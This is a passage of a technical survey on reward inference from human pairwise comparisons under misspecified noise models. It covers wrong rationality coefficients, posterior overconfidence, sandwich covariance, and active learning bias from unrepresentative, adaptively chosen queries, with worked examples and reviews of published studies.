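A query learner can behave like the patient seller. Suppose the learner in the coffee task considers only two sets of weights, laptop-only and person-only, but the person cares mildly about both distances. In one query, one route is 3 better than the other on distance from the laptop and equal on distance from the person. A second query swaps the two distances. The person takes the better route 70% of the time in both queries. Laptop-only weights predict 95% for the first query and 50% for the second, and person-only weights predict 50% and 95%.

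A learner that leans towards laptop-only weights gets the highest expected information gain from the laptop query. If laptop-only weights were wrong, the person would often pick the worse route, which would be strong evidence against those weights. The person picks the worse route 30% of the time, which is closer to the 50% expected under person-only weights than to the 5% expected under laptop-only weights. Each answer therefore multiplies the odds in favor of person-only weights by about 1.3 on average (a geometric mean). Once the learner leans towards person-only weights, it switches to the person query, and the evidence then favors laptop-only weights.

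The learner can still be highly confident for a while. If it starts from even odds and the person picks the better route five times in a row, which has a 17% chance of happening, its probability for laptop-only weights rises to 0.96. A single choice of the worse route then lowers it to 0.70.

Fudenberg and colleagues give a condition that rules out such swings. If one candidate is at least as close to the truth as the other for every available action, beliefs converge no matter how patient the agent is. The coffee example violates this condition, because laptop-only weights fit better on one query and person-only weights on the other.

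### What carries over from payoffs to information

The theorem that the posterior follows the best fit for the queries asked so far applies to any selection rule based on the posterior, including one that maximises expected information gain. Esponda and Pouzo note that their equilibrium analysis does not require the agent to choose optimally, so it covers the rule that prefers close calls unchanged.

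Maximising expected information gain fits it too, but the definition of equilibrium then excludes almost nothing. A learner that is certain of a reward expects no information from any query, so all queries tie for best, and any set of query shares with a single best-fitting reward is an equilibrium. To find out where such a learner goes, one has to compare the queries while it is nearly but not completely certain. For a narrow posterior, the expected information gain of a pairwise query is approximately

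½ × p(1 − p) × (posterior variance of the gap between the two options)

where p is the predicted probability that the person picks the first option. The factor p(1 − p) favors close calls. The variance favors pairs whose gap the learner has measured poorly, and this can bring the learner back to A and C.

In the three-option example, suppose that the learner has asked only about neighbouring pairs, equally often. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.197 for a neighbouring pair and 0.105 for A and C. But the gap between A and C is the sum of two separately measured gaps, so its variance is twice as large, and 2 × 0.105 is slightly more than 0.197. The learner therefore asks about A and C, in the long run in 28% of its queries. The predicted probability for A over C is then 0.75, close to the 0.73 that equal shares give.

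This relatively good result depends on the particular log-odds. In the table, the log-odds of A over C stay at 0.5 while those for the two neighbouring pairs vary.

| True log-odds for neighbouring pairs | Long-run share of A–C queries | Predicted probability of A over C (true value 0.62) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 28% | 0.75 |
| 1.2, at least 7% of early queries about A–C | 24% | 0.79 |
| 1.2, fewer than 7% of early queries about A–C | 0% | 0.92 |
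| 1.5 | 0% | 0.95 |

With log-odds of 1.5, the learner stops asking about A and C even if it started with equal shares. With log-odds of 1.2, whether it stops depends on the early queries. Maximising expected information gain is therefore safer than asking about close calls in this example, but it can lead to the same result. This happens when the model predicts the answer for the unasked pair so confidently that the query has little expected information gain, even with a large variance.

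Another problem is that the usual objective of Bayesian design refers to the true parameter value, which does not exist if the model is wrong (*Gibbs optimal design of experiments*, 2023). One can reinterpret the objective as information about the best-fitting value. But in the three-option example that value changes with the queries, so a learner that chooses its own queries also affects which value it learns about.

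### How small errors in the model become large errors in the reward

The three-option person's choices depart a long way from the Bradley–Terry model. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a tiny departure could seriously distort the inferred reward. They studied learners that infer a reward from demonstrations by maximum likelihood. In large samples, maximum likelihood and Bayesian inference have the same target, the best-fitting reward.

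Their first theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, any assumed model of the person, any dataset and any error ε > 0. There is always a possible person whose behaviour is within ε of the model, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, in every state and for every reward, but for whom the learner's reward is badly wrong. The squared error in the reward parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two allowed parameter vectors. Every demonstrated action is the one that this person was most likely to take, so the error isn't due to unlucky data.

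The proof alters the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the dataset. With continuous actions, a spike at one action can greatly change its likelihood while barely affecting the overall distribution. Hong and colleagues regard this construction as adversarial and unlikely in practice. The construction also has no direct counterpart for pairwise queries, where the person has only two possible answers, each typically with substantial probability.

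Their second theorem gives a condition that prevents the problem. The log-probability of each action, under both the true and the assumed model, must curve downwards in the reward parameters by at least some fixed amount c. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most

(2/c) × (average divergence between the person and the model)

The average covers the states that the person actually visits and uses only the true reward. More accurate models of people therefore guarantee proportionally more accurate inferred rewards. Roughly, the condition requires that once raising an option's reward has made the person more likely to choose it, raising the reward further never makes them less likely to. For example, Hong and colleagues say that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate becomes even more rewarding. They also construct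 a simple navigation task that violates the condition, so the condition can fail without an adversary.

For a query learner, the constant c depends on the queries. Suppose a person has a weight of 1 on distance from the laptop, β is 1, and being shown first adds 0.1 to an option's log-odds. The noise model ignores this order effect, and the software always shows the better route first. The table compares a learner that asks only about nearly identical routes with one that asks about clearly different ones.

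| Lead of the better route | True probability of choosing it | Model's probability at the true weight | Divergence (nats) | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.525 | 0.0012 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.957 | 0.953 | 0.0002 | 1.03 |

The bias is the same in both rows, and the model's probabilities are nearly right in both. But the learner that asks about nearly identical routes estimates that the person cares about the laptop twice as much as they do, while the other learner's estimate is off by 3%. The curvature is p(1 − p) times the square of the lead, which is about 0.0025 in the first row and 0.37 in the second. The bound on the squared error is therefore about 1 in the first row and 0.001 in the second, and the actual squared errors are close to these bounds.

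Expected information gain avoids nearly identical routes, but a rule that looks only for close calls would seek them out.

With several weights, the condition cannot hold for each query separately. A choice between two routes that differ only in distance from the laptop gives no information about the weight on distance from the person, so the log-probability of the answer does not change with that weight. Only the average over a varied set of queries can have the necessary curvature. A learner that concentrates on a few kinds of query may estimate some weights reliably but leave others sensitive to small errors in the noise model.

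Hong and colleagues tested the more optimistic theorem in simulated grid worlds and a moon-landing game. The simulated people had biases such as short-sightedness or a mistaken idea of how their actions affected the world. Small divergences from the assumed model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and the same was true for a bias derived from real people's play. The demonstrators in these experiments chose their own actions, so the results do not cover a learner that also uses its wrong model to choose queries. Sloman and colleagues found active learning bias in that case.

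## Posterior overconfidence

If the noise model is wrong, the posterior can concentrate around the wrong reward, be narrower than the evidence justifies, or both.

The person who favors whichever route comes first on the screen has a true weight of 1, but a learner that asked only about nearly identical routes fitted a weight of 2. The model reproduces this person's answer probabilities exactly at that weight, so the posterior has the right width for an estimate of 2. After 6,400 answers, the learner's 95% interval contains 2 about 95% of the time and the true weight about 2% of the time.

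If a person repeats their last answer half the time and otherwise considers a question afresh, in the long run they pick each option as often as the model predicts, so the posterior settles on the true weight. But repeats come in runs, which triples the variance of the share of A answers. Because the learner treats the answers as independent, its 95% interval contains the true weight only 74% of the time, and more answers do not improve that figure.

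### Why the posterior keeps narrowing

The width of a posterior depends on how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its peak. In the Bradley–Terry model with a single weight, an answer to a query in which one option leads by x on the feature adds this much curvature:

β² × x² × p(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the first option. The answer itself does not appear. At a given weight, an answer that contradicts the model narrows the posterior exactly as much as one that agrees with it. Erratic answers can move the peak, but the noise model has already fixed how much precision each of them adds.

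A classical result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, holds that with many answers and a correct model, the posterior is approximately normal and its width matches the variation of the estimate over repeated samples. Kleijn and van der Vaart extended the theorem to wrong models. The posterior is still approximately normal and centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, but the two widths no longer agree:

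posterior covariance ≈ H⁻¹ / N

sampling covariance ≈ H⁻¹ J H⁻¹ / N

H is the average curvature per answer at the best-fitting reward. J is the covariance of the gradient of the log-likelihood for one answer. In the Bradley–Terry model, that gradient is βx(y − p), where y is 1 if the person picks the first option and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call the second formula the sandwich covariance because J sits between two copies of H⁻¹. If the model is correct, y − p has variance p(1 − p), so J equals H and the two formulas agree.

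Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a model that assumes measurement noise with a variance of 1 when the true variance is σ². The posterior's standard deviation is 1/√N, while the estimate's is σ/√N. If σ is 2, a 95% interval contains the best-fitting value 67% of the time. If σ is ½, it nearly always does, so a wrong model can also make the learner underconfident.

According to Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, no unbiased estimator of the best-fitting value can have a smaller variance than the sandwich covariance when the true model is unknown. A narrower posterior therefore overstates the precision achievable with those answers. Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, found that decisions based on a normal distribution with the sandwich covariance have a lower average loss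 in large samples than decisions based on the ordinary posterior.

In Jayasinghe and colleagues' proof for adaptive Bradley–Terry comparisons, the difference between the outcome y and its predicted probability p averages zero for every query, whatever came before. If the model is wrong, this difference averages zero only over the whole mix of queries, so when queries are adaptive, chance changes in the mix also move the estimate.

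The sandwich covariance also corrects only the posterior's width. It describes uncertainty about the best-fitting reward, which may be far from the true one. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, asked when a Bayesian who admits that the model may be wrong would still end up certain of the best-fitting value. They found that this happens under a prior that treats the model's error as negligible and keeps the assumed error as small as possible even after the data show a bad fit. The result fails under small changes to such a prior. They propose intervals whose width is proportional to a measure of how badly the best fit misses the data, so a poor fit keeps the interval wide even with unlimited data.

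This helps only if the queries can reveal the poor fit. A learner finds a misfit if it asks the three-option person from the last section about all three pairs, but if it asks only about the two neighbouring pairs, it finds none and has no basis for widening its interval.

### One answer with the wrong β

Suppose either A or B is better by one unit, with equal prior odds. The person answers with a β of 1 and so picks the better option 73.1% of the time. The learner assumes a β of 5, which would make that rate 99.3%.

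After one answer, the learner is 99.3% sure that the option the person picked is better. It is wrong 26.9% of the time.

The mistake persists because the learner then has little incentive to repeat the question. Its expected information gain from asking is 0.65 nats before the first answer, out of a possible 0.69, but only 0.03 nats afterwards. With the correct β, the expected gain falls only from 0.111 to 0.088 nats.

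Suppose the software drops a pair once the expected information gain falls below 0.04 nats. The learner that assumes a β of 5 stops after one answer. The learner with the correct β keeps going until the person has picked one option three more times than the other, which takes about six questions on average. It then reports 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time.

Without a cutoff, the learner moves on whenever another question looks better. Suppose a second pair is unrelated to the first, and the learner knows only the size of its gap. A learner that assumes a β of 5 would rather ask about this pair than return to the first one if the gap is at least 0.1 units, whereas with the correct β the gap would have to be at least 0.88 units.

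If the learner had to keep asking about A and B, it would almost certainly recover. With equal prior odds, learners with the correct and the wrong β both favor whichever option the person has picked more often, so they differ only in confidence. After three picks of A and two of B, the correct probability that A is better is 73%, but the learner with the wrong β still assigns 99.3%.

### Gains that the learner only appears to make

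Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* that expected information gain depends on the noise model in two ways. The learner uses the model to compute the posterior that would follow each answer, and to weight each answer by its probability. An error in the model therefore makes the learner misjudge both how often each answer will come and how much it will learn from it.

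Comparing the predicted information gain with the measured gain does not expose the error. In the example, the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.04 nats whichever option the person picks, so the learner records the gain it predicted. It would record the same gain even if the person answered by tossing a coin. A fall in entropy measures how much more certain the learner has become, whether or not that certainty is justified.

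*Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) defines a measure that does depend on the truth, the expected generalised information gain. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the posterior to the prior probability of what is actually true, averaged over the answers that the true model produces. Here, the learner's probability for the better option rises from 0.5 to 0.993 in 73.1% of cases, a gain of 0.69 nats, and falls from 0.5 to 0.007 in the other 26.9%, a loss of 4.31 nats. The average is −0.66 nats.

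| Assumed β (true β is 1) | Gain the learner expects (nats) | Gain measured against the truth (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.041 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.328 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 0.653 | −0.658 |

The figure is negative once the assumed β exceeds about 2.2, meaning that, by this measure, the learner would have done better to keep its even odds and not ask. A β that is too low never makes the answer harmful in this example, but the learner undervalues the question by a factor of eight, so it may not ask it.

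The calculation requires the true noise model, which a designer does not know. Catanach and Das suggest repeating it for each of a set of plausible models, which is easy when only β is uncertain.

### When a wrong β only rescales the reward

Both learners in the example favor the same option. If the weights are free to take any size, a wrong β affects at most the learner's confidence in its ranking of the options, because the weights can absorb the error. For example, if the true β is 1 and the learner assumes 5, it fits weights one fifth of their true size and predicts every choice correctly. With enough answers, its confidence in the ranking is also unaffected. The smaller scale matters only if a designer later combines the reward with something in fixed units, such as a penalty for delay.

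Many learners restrict the size of the weights. Suppose a learner with two features fixes the length of the weight vector at 1, so that only its direction is unknown, and each query's lead is a vector of length 1 in a random direction. The errors from a wrong β then cancel, so the best-fitting direction is the true one. The table gives approximate figures after 400 answers from a person with a β of 1.

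| Assumed β | Standard deviation of the posterior | Actual standard deviation of the estimate | How often the 95% interval contains the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18.7° | 8.5° | Almost always |
| 1 | 8.3° | 8.3° | 95% |
| 5 | 3.7° | 9.4° | 57% |

The curvature H is proportional to the assumed β in this case, so assuming a β five times too high narrows the posterior as much as collecting five times as many answers would. Assuming a β five times too low barely reduces accuracy but makes the posterior far too wide.

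With a less balanced set of queries, even the direction of the inferred weights is wrong. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 on distance from the laptop and 0.8 on distance from the person, and the learner asks equally often about routes that differ by 1 on only one distance. The person answering picks the better route 65% of the time on laptop queries and 69% on person queries. A learner that assumes a β of 5 and a weight vector of length 1 cannot fit both rates. Its best fit has weights of about 0.17 and 0.99, which predict 70% for laptop queries, close to the actual rate, but 99% for person queries. The learner then rejects a route that is 2 better on distance from the laptop and 1 worse on distance from the person, although the person answering would favor it.

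Reliability that varies between queries also changes the ranking, even when the weights are free. Suppose someone cares equally about both distances, with true weights of 1, but finds danger to the laptop hard to judge. They answer laptop queries with a β of 0.5 and person queries with a β of 2. A learner that assumes a β of 1 throughout fits weights of 0.5 and 2. It mistakes the person's uncertainty about the laptop for caring less about it, and more answers make it more confident in the wrong weights. For this reason, Horter and colleagues argue that β should depend on context when training language models, with lower values where cognitive biases are likely to distort people's judgment.

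Differences between people have a similar effect when a designer pools their answers. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) simulated judges who differed in how sharply they told items apart and in which items they favored, with 4,800 comparisons from each. Over 50 repetitions, a single Bradley–Terry model for all the judges never recovered the correct ranking. A model that gave each judge a separate sensitivity, which plays the role of β, recovered it 35 times, and one that also allowed for judges' own tastes recovered it 48 times. On one real dataset, every method, including this last model, reversed the ranking after the researchers injected a large volume of biased comparisons.

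Some of this uncertainty cannot be reduced by asking the same people again. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs two populations whose true rankings of a pair of options are opposite, but whose answers have the same distribution when each person compares the pair a given number of times.

### Experiments with an assumed β

Ghosal and colleagues ran the main experimental study of a wrong β. Their simulated task was a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours. A reward function assigns a value to each colour, and the four values form a unit vector. They approximated the set of possible vectors with 1,000 candidates. The simulated person answered five randomly chosen queries, either by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes, or stopping the robot partway along one.

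Three learners interpreted the feedback. The default learner assumed a β of 1, the fitted learner estimated β from calibration rewards, and the oracle was given the true β. The measure was regret, which is 0 if the robot acts as well as possible under the true reward and 1 if it does no better than a robot that moves at random.

The fitted learner's estimate of β was off by about 0.05 on average, and its regret was close to the oracle's. The default learner did much worse when the person was noisier than it assumed. When the person was more consistent than it assumed, its regret was about the same as the others', but it estimated the reward values less accurately. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a designer who cannot estimate β well should err on the low side.

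The first of the three propositions offered to explain the asymmetry is that, if the person never makes a mistake, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes. This does not hold as stated. The proof drops the denominator of the Boltzmann-rational formula, and the coffee task is a counterexample. Someone with the mixed weights who never errs picks route B on the even trade-off, but at an assumed β of 1 that answer has a probability of 0.88 under the person-only weights and only 0.60 under the mixed weights. The proposition becomes true only as the assumed β grows without limit.

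The second proposition is that the posterior concentrates as the assumed β increases. The proof compares β = 0, where the posterior equals the prior, with the limit as β grows without bound, where only rewards under which the person's choice was the best one available keep any probability.

If the person chooses an option that is worse than the best one by Δ under the true reward, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−βΔ), where β is the value the learner assumes. Each mistake therefore counts against the true reward exponentially in the assumed β. In the coffee task, someone with laptop-only weights and a β of 1 has a 21% chance of answering two even trade-offs with one A and one B. After those answers, a learner that assumes a β of 1 gives the mixed weights a probability of 0.534. A learner that assumes a β of 5 gives them 0.999, because at that β someone who cares about only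 one feature would almost never slip.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people who made systematic errors. When the demonstrators were both short-sighted and too impressed by extreme moments, average regret was 0.37 for the default learner, 0.11 for the learner that fitted β and 0.05 for a learner that knew the biases exactly. The standard errors were about 0.1, so the gap between the fitted learner and the one that knew the biases could be chance. Fitting β did not help with people who were too optimistic about what would happen next. No value of β comes close to describing such people when the bias is strong.

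When the learner chooses its own queries, it uses β both to choose them and to interpret the answers. Ghosal and colleagues separated the two uses by giving the learner the correct β for one and the default β for the other.

| True β: demonstrations, comparisons, stops | Assumed β | Where the correct β mattered more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 10, 1 | 1 | Choosing the type of query |
| 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 10 | Interpreting the answers |

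In the first row, the default makes the learner undervalue comparisons, which are this person's most reliable feedback. In the second, the learner mostly requests demonstrations, the most reliable type, but greatly overestimates their reliability. Even if a person is equally reliable in every format, the best query depends on β. Comparisons gave more information than demonstrations at low β and less at high β.

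In a user study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards that the researchers specified. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard by having the marker move six steps a second and keep sliding if the person pressed nothing. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and from actively chosen feedback (p = 0.0001), but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The error bars treat the 35 trials as independent, but trials by the same person are probably related. That would make the bars too narrow, for the same reason that repeated answers make a posterior too narrow.

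Later work mostly supports the advice to err toward a low β. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) trained learners on demonstrations from four kinds of simulated expert, from random to optimal, and tried all four values of β on each, with 30 repetitions. With little data, the learner did best when it assumed the expert was less consistent than it really was. With up to 15 demonstrations, the correct β mattered more, but a slight underestimate was still better than an overestimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports similar benefits from a 2022 study by Daniels-Koch and Freedman, who let β depend on the query and the person answering.

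Two other studies found little harm from a wrong β. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) kept a Bradley–Terry model with a fixed noise level while varying the amount and type of true noise. The estimates on three test problems were fairly robust, and they generally improved when the answers were less noisy than the model assumed. Assuming too much noise means assuming too low a β, which is the harmless direction of error.

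*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) added random amounts of up to 1, 2 or 3 to the β values that its learner used to choose questions and the people to answer them, and performance remained stable. But it perturbed β only in this selection step, so the result does not cover a learner that also interprets the answers with the wrong β. Selection did suffer in the experiments by Ghosal and colleagues, where the true β values for different kinds of feedback differed by a factor of 100.

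## Adaptive queries and unrepresentative queries

A learner that picks its own queries differs from one that asks random target queries in two ways. It reacts to the answers, including the mistaken ones, and it ends up with a mix of queries unlike the target queries. A designer needs to know which difference causes the harm. Writing the whole list of queries in advance would prevent harm caused by reacting to answers, but if the mix is the cause, a list with the same mix would be just as harmful.

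### A learner that has nothing to react to

Suppose the person in the coffee task gives each route a numerical rating, and the learner assumes that the rating is a weighted sum of features plus normal noise with a known standard deviation σ. If S is the posterior covariance of the weights and φ is the list of features of the next route, then

new S⁻¹ = old S⁻¹ + φφᵀ/σ²

expected information gain = ½ log(1 + φᵀSφ/σ²)

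Neither formula includes the ratings, so, as Sloman and colleagues point out, the learner could choose its best list of queries before anyone answered. If such a learner is biased, the bias can't come from adapting its queries to the answers.

The learner's estimate can be badly biased. Let x be a route's distance from the laptop, scaled so that the target routes are spread evenly from −1 to 1. The person's true rating is x − x², because they like extra distance up to a point and then find it a nuisance. The learner fits a straight line. A line's most uncertain prediction is always at one end of the range, so the learner queries x = −1 half the time and x = 1 the other half. The true ratings at those points are −2 and 0, and the line x − 1 passes through both. That line predicts a rating of −1 for the middle route, which the person rates 0.

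The best line for the target routes is x − 1/3. Its average squared error is 0.089, compared with 0.533 for the learner's line, six times as much. The table also includes the effect of noise, with σ = 5 and a prior too vague to affect the results.

| Answers | Average squared error, queries at the two ends | Average squared error, queries spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.87 | 5.09 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
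| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.14 |

The informative queries do better at first because they estimate the line precisely with fewer answers. After about 38 answers they do worse, because the error from asking in unrepresentative places exceeds the error from noise.

This analysis goes back to *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design* (Box and Draper, 1959), which divided the error of a fitted curve into a part due to noise and a part due to the curve having the wrong shape. Box and Draper worked through the same case of a line fitted to a quadratic on the range from −1 to 1, and they allowed measurements outside that range. The measurements should be spread as widely as possible if only noise matters, but their root-mean-square distance from the centre should be 0.58 if only shape matters. The best distance is 0.62 when the two parts of the error are equal, and still only 0.72 when noise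 contributes four times as much as shape. Box and Draper concluded that an experimenter who had to ignore one of the two might do better to ignore the noise.

They also proved a general result for fitting a polynomial of too low a degree. Whatever the missing terms are, the average error due to shape is smallest when the design matches the target range on certain moments (averages of powers of x). For a line fitted to a quadratic, these are the averages of x, x² and x³.

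Box and Draper also required that a design give the experimenter a good chance of noticing that the curve is inadequate. The learner's queries in the example fail this requirement because a line can pass through any two points, so no number of ratings at x = −1 and x = 1 will reveal a misfit. A few ratings of the middle route would reveal it.

### The polynomial simulations

Sloman and colleagues simulated this kind of learner. They define active learning bias as a ratio:

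active learning bias = (learner's average loss on target queries / best-fitting parameter's average loss on them) − 1

The loss is the negative log of the probability the learner gave to the actual outcome. The target queries were values of x spread evenly from 0 to 100. The true curve was a quadratic with randomly drawn coefficients, and the noise had a standard deviation of 100. In each of 1,000 runs, one learner chose 100 queries by expected information gain, and another drew its queries at random from the target distribution.

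When the learner fitted a quadratic or a cubic, either of which can reproduce the true function, its loss fell faster with the chosen queries than with random ones, and the final loss was the same with both. When it fitted a line, which cannot, the unrepresentative chosen queries left it with a higher loss than random queries did.

The bias also grew with the model's error, which Sloman and colleagues measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and the best fit. They found the same relationship when they fitted a quadratic to a cubic truth. The learner's choices depended only on its model and prior, which were the same in every run of a given experiment, so the same unrepresentative queries did more harm when the truth was further from a line. This rules out the explanation they had expected, that a learner with a more mistaken model would choose worse queries. Other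 restrictions on the range of queries, unrelated to information gain, produced the same pattern.

### Why assuming more noise helped

Sloman and colleagues then set the learner's assumed noise standard deviation to 1,000, ten times the true value, and the active learning bias disappeared.

They considered two explanations. The first is that a learner that expects more noise makes vaguer predictions, which overlap more with the truth, so its model is less wrong by their measure. Consistent with this, the largest divergence in the simulations fell from 4.44 to 1.85. The second is that the assumed noise also affects which queries have the highest expected information gain, so the new queries might have been safer.

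To find out, they gave the learner that assumed more noise the same queries that the learner with the correct noise assumption had chosen. The bias shrank by almost as much as before, so the change in queries explained almost none of the reduction.

However, the extra noise may have improved the score without improving the learned line. Under a normal noise model, a prediction that misses by e adds e²/2σ² to the log loss, so multiplying σ by ten divides that penalty by a hundred, while the best-fitting line does not depend on the assumed noise. The change still helps someone who needs well-calibrated probabilities, because the learner no longer makes confident predictions that turn out wrong. It helps much less if the goal is for a robot to take the route with the highest predicted rating, since a vague prediction and a confident one with the same average lead to the same route.

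The results were weaker when answers were yes or no. Sloman and colleagues repeated the experiment with a logistic model, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, and fitted a straight line to log-odds that were actually quadratic. Adaptively chosen queries again did worse than random ones. Assuming noisier answers reduced the bias at every step but never removed it. One likely reason is that the weights can grow to offset a lower assumed β, so the assumption has much less effect as answers accumulate.

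### Choices between gambles

The other simulation is closer to reward inference. Each question offered a gamble, with probability p of winning an amount G and otherwise losing an amount L, against the certainty of no change. There were 200 randomly generated gambles, and the target distribution gave each the same weight. The learner assumed expected utility theory, the classical account in which people weight each outcome by its probability:

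V = p × G^α − (1 − p) × L^α

The probability of accepting the gamble was 1/(1 + exp(−εV)), where V is the gap in score between the two options and ε is the rationality coefficient. The learner had to estimate only α, which could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed as a better description of such choices. It distorts the probabilities and multiplies losses by a loss-aversion factor, which Sloman and colleagues drew from between 1 and 2:

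V = w(p) × G^α − w(1 − p) × Λ × L^α

The prospect theory parameters were set so that no value of α in the learner's model could mimic them. When people followed expected utility theory, both learners approached the lowest possible loss, and the one that chose its queries approached it faster. When people followed prospect theory, the learner that chose its queries had a consistently higher loss on the 200 gambles than the one that asked at random. Larger model errors generally went with more bias, although the relationship was looser than in the polynomial case. Assuming that choices were noisier than they really were, with an ε of 0.1 when the true value was 1, reduced the bias.

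The choice of queries can hide the problem. One example is a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing 10. Under expected utility theory, V is zero for every α, so the learner always predicts a 50% chance of acceptance. The question therefore has no expected information gain, and the learner never asks it. Someone who weights probabilities correctly, with an α of 0.5 and a loss-aversion factor of 1.5, accepts this gamble only 31% of the time. Asking the question repeatedly would reveal the loss aversion that the learner's model leaves out.

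In the gamble model, unlike the ratings model, the best query can depend on earlier answers. The simulation shows that adapting queries to earlier answers and asking unrepresentative questions are together harmful when the model is wrong, but not how much each contributes.

### Accurate learners with unrepresentative queries

If unrepresentative queries are the cause, the obvious remedy is to make them more representative. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, tested this and found that it is not the whole answer. They start by splitting a learner's average squared error on the target queries into three parts. Here "best" is the prediction of the best predictor the model allows, and "learned" is the learner's own prediction:

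error = average of (best − truth)² + average of (learned − best)² + 2 × average of (best − truth) × (learned − best)

The learner's queries cannot change the first part. The second is the extra error from not having found the best predictor. The third is positive if the learner's mistakes point in the same direction as the model's, which they call amplification, and negative if the two partly cancel.

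They also prove an upper bound on the error. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and when A is negative it reads

error ≤ C × [M² + 224 Y² log(|F|/δ)/(3n) − 2A]

- C is the largest ratio, over all queries, between how common a query is among the target queries and how common it is among those asked.
- M is the largest gap between the best predictor and the truth.
- Y limits the size of the answers, |F| is the number of candidate predictors, and n is the number of answers.
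- A is the average of (learned − best) × (best − truth) over the queries asked.

If A is positive, 128 replaces 224 and √3 replaces the 2 in front of A.

A positive product raises the error in the first formula but lowers the bound in the second, because the first averages over the target queries and the second over the queries asked. In the rating example, the best line is 2/3 too high at both ends of the range, and the learned line is 2/3 below the best line, so A is −4/9. The learner has corrected the model's error at the only two places it asked about, which makes its other predictions worse.

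Two assumptions limit how the bound applies to adaptive learning. First, every possible query must have some chance of being asked. The rating learner never asks about the middle of the range, so C is infinite and the bound is useless for it. Second, the proof treats the queries as independent draws from one fixed distribution, so the theorem covers unrepresentative queries but not learners that choose queries based on earlier answers.

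Tang and colleagues propose two selection rules. The first, R-I, multiplies expected information gain by a factor that rewards representative queries:

1 − λ × (distance to the target queries after adding this one) / (distance before)

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of how much two samples differ, and λ sets the weight given to representativeness. The second rule, R-IDeA, multiplies the first rule's score by another factor meant to favor queries that make the two kinds of error cancel. The learner trains a second predictor that fits the answers so far but disagrees with the first, and favors queries on which the two predictors differ by more than a threshold τ.

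They compared these rules with random queries and with plain expected information gain on three simulated problems:

- **A line fitted to a quadratic**, with 10 queries in each of 20 runs. R-I had a lower error than both random queries and plain information gain, and R-IDeA had the lowest.
- **Locating two sources from the strength of their combined signal**, with 30 queries and wrong assumptions about the background level and the strength of the sources. R-I beat plain information gain. R-IDeA had the lowest error and the least representative queries of all.
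- **Choosing when to take blood samples after a dose of a drug**, with 10 samples over 24 hours and a model that assumed two routes of absorption when there was one. Again R-IDeA had the lowest error and the least representative queries.

In the second problem, plain information gain and R-I chose more representative queries as the run went on, while their error rose slightly. When the model was correct, the representativeness of the queries made little difference in any of the three problems.

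Unrepresentative queries can give accurate results, as the example of the line shows. Suppose the learner asks half its questions at x = −0.577 and half at x = 0.577. These queries aren't spread evenly over the routes, but they have the same averages of x, x² and x³ as an even spread, and those are the averages that matter in Box and Draper's theorem. With enough answers, the learner finds the best line, x − 1/3, exactly, so its queries are as good as representative ones for this model and this kind of error. To choose such queries, a designer has to know what kind of error to expect.

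It is less clear that cancelling errors explain R-IDeA's success. Tang and colleagues note that the third part of the decomposition vanishes in linear regression, because the best line's errors are uncorrelated with any other line. The first of their three problems is a linear regression, so R-IDeA must have won there by getting closer to the best line. The theorem linking the second predictor to cancellation also does not hold as stated. Under the theorem, the size of the gap between the learned and best predictions determines the sign of the product (learned − best) × (best − truth). But if the best prediction is 1 below the truth at its worst and the learned prediction is 3 above the best one, the gap exceeds the theorem's threshold of 2 while the product is −3. In practice, R-IDeA looks for queries on which two predictors that fit the data disagree, which may be a good idea for other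 reasons.

The two new rules also performed worse than random queries in some cases. With λ at 0.25, both did worse when Tang and colleagues added a cubic term to the true curve, and R-IDeA did worse in the blood-sampling problem. With λ at 1, R-IDeA did worse in the source problem. The best threshold τ was 0.5 in one problem and 10 in another, and Tang and colleagues leave open how to choose these settings without knowing the truth.

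### Replaying the questions with fresh answers

In a Bradley–Terry model, which queries are informative depends on the weights that the learner is still estimating, so a good list of queries has to depend on the answers. Separating the two causes takes an experiment with three learners:

1. One learner chooses its queries adaptively and learns from the answers.
2. Another learner gets the same list of queries, but the person answers every one of them afresh.
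3. A control learner asks random target queries.

All three learners start from the same prior, and the experimenter scores them on the target queries. The second learner, the replay, gets queries exactly as unrepresentative as the first's, but they can't depend on chance errors in the answers it learns from. The gap between the first two learners is therefore the effect of choosing queries in reaction to earlier answers, and the gap between the replay and the control is the effect of the mix of queries.

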